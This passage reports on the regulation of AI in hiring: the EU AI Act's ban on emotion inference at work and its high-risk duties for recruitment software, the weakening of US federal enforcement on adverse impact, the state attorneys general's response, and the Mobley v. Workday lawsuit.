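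Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, and the European Commission's guidelines apply it to recruitment. A vendor could no longer sell EU employers a system like Aspiring Minds's, which scored job seekers' positive emotion from their faces and voices. New evidence on emotion scoring in actual hiring will therefore have to come from outside the EU. Scoring a transcript for problem solving is still allowed.

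The AI Act also classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Its developers will have to examine their data for possible bias, document the software's accuracy and make human oversight possible. The EU postponed the deadline from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. These duties should lead vendors to produce more evidence, though much of the documentation will go to regulators and not to the public.

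In the United States, federal enforcement on adverse impact has weakened. HR Dive reported in 2025 that the EEOC had withdrawn its guidance on AI and workplace discrimination, although the underlying laws still applied. According to Mills, the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that the EEOC's guidelines on adverse impact conflict with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. In September, attorneys general from 14 states responded that employers can still be liable for discriminatory outcomes under federal and state law, whatever their intent.

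With less federal enforcement, more of the evidence may come from private lawsuits. In June 2026, a federal judge allowed most of the claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed. The plaintiffs allege that applicant screening by Workday, a software company, disadvantages people by race, age and disability. The ruling doesn't decide whether they are right, but when a case proceeds, the court can make a vendor hand over data that researchers rarely see.
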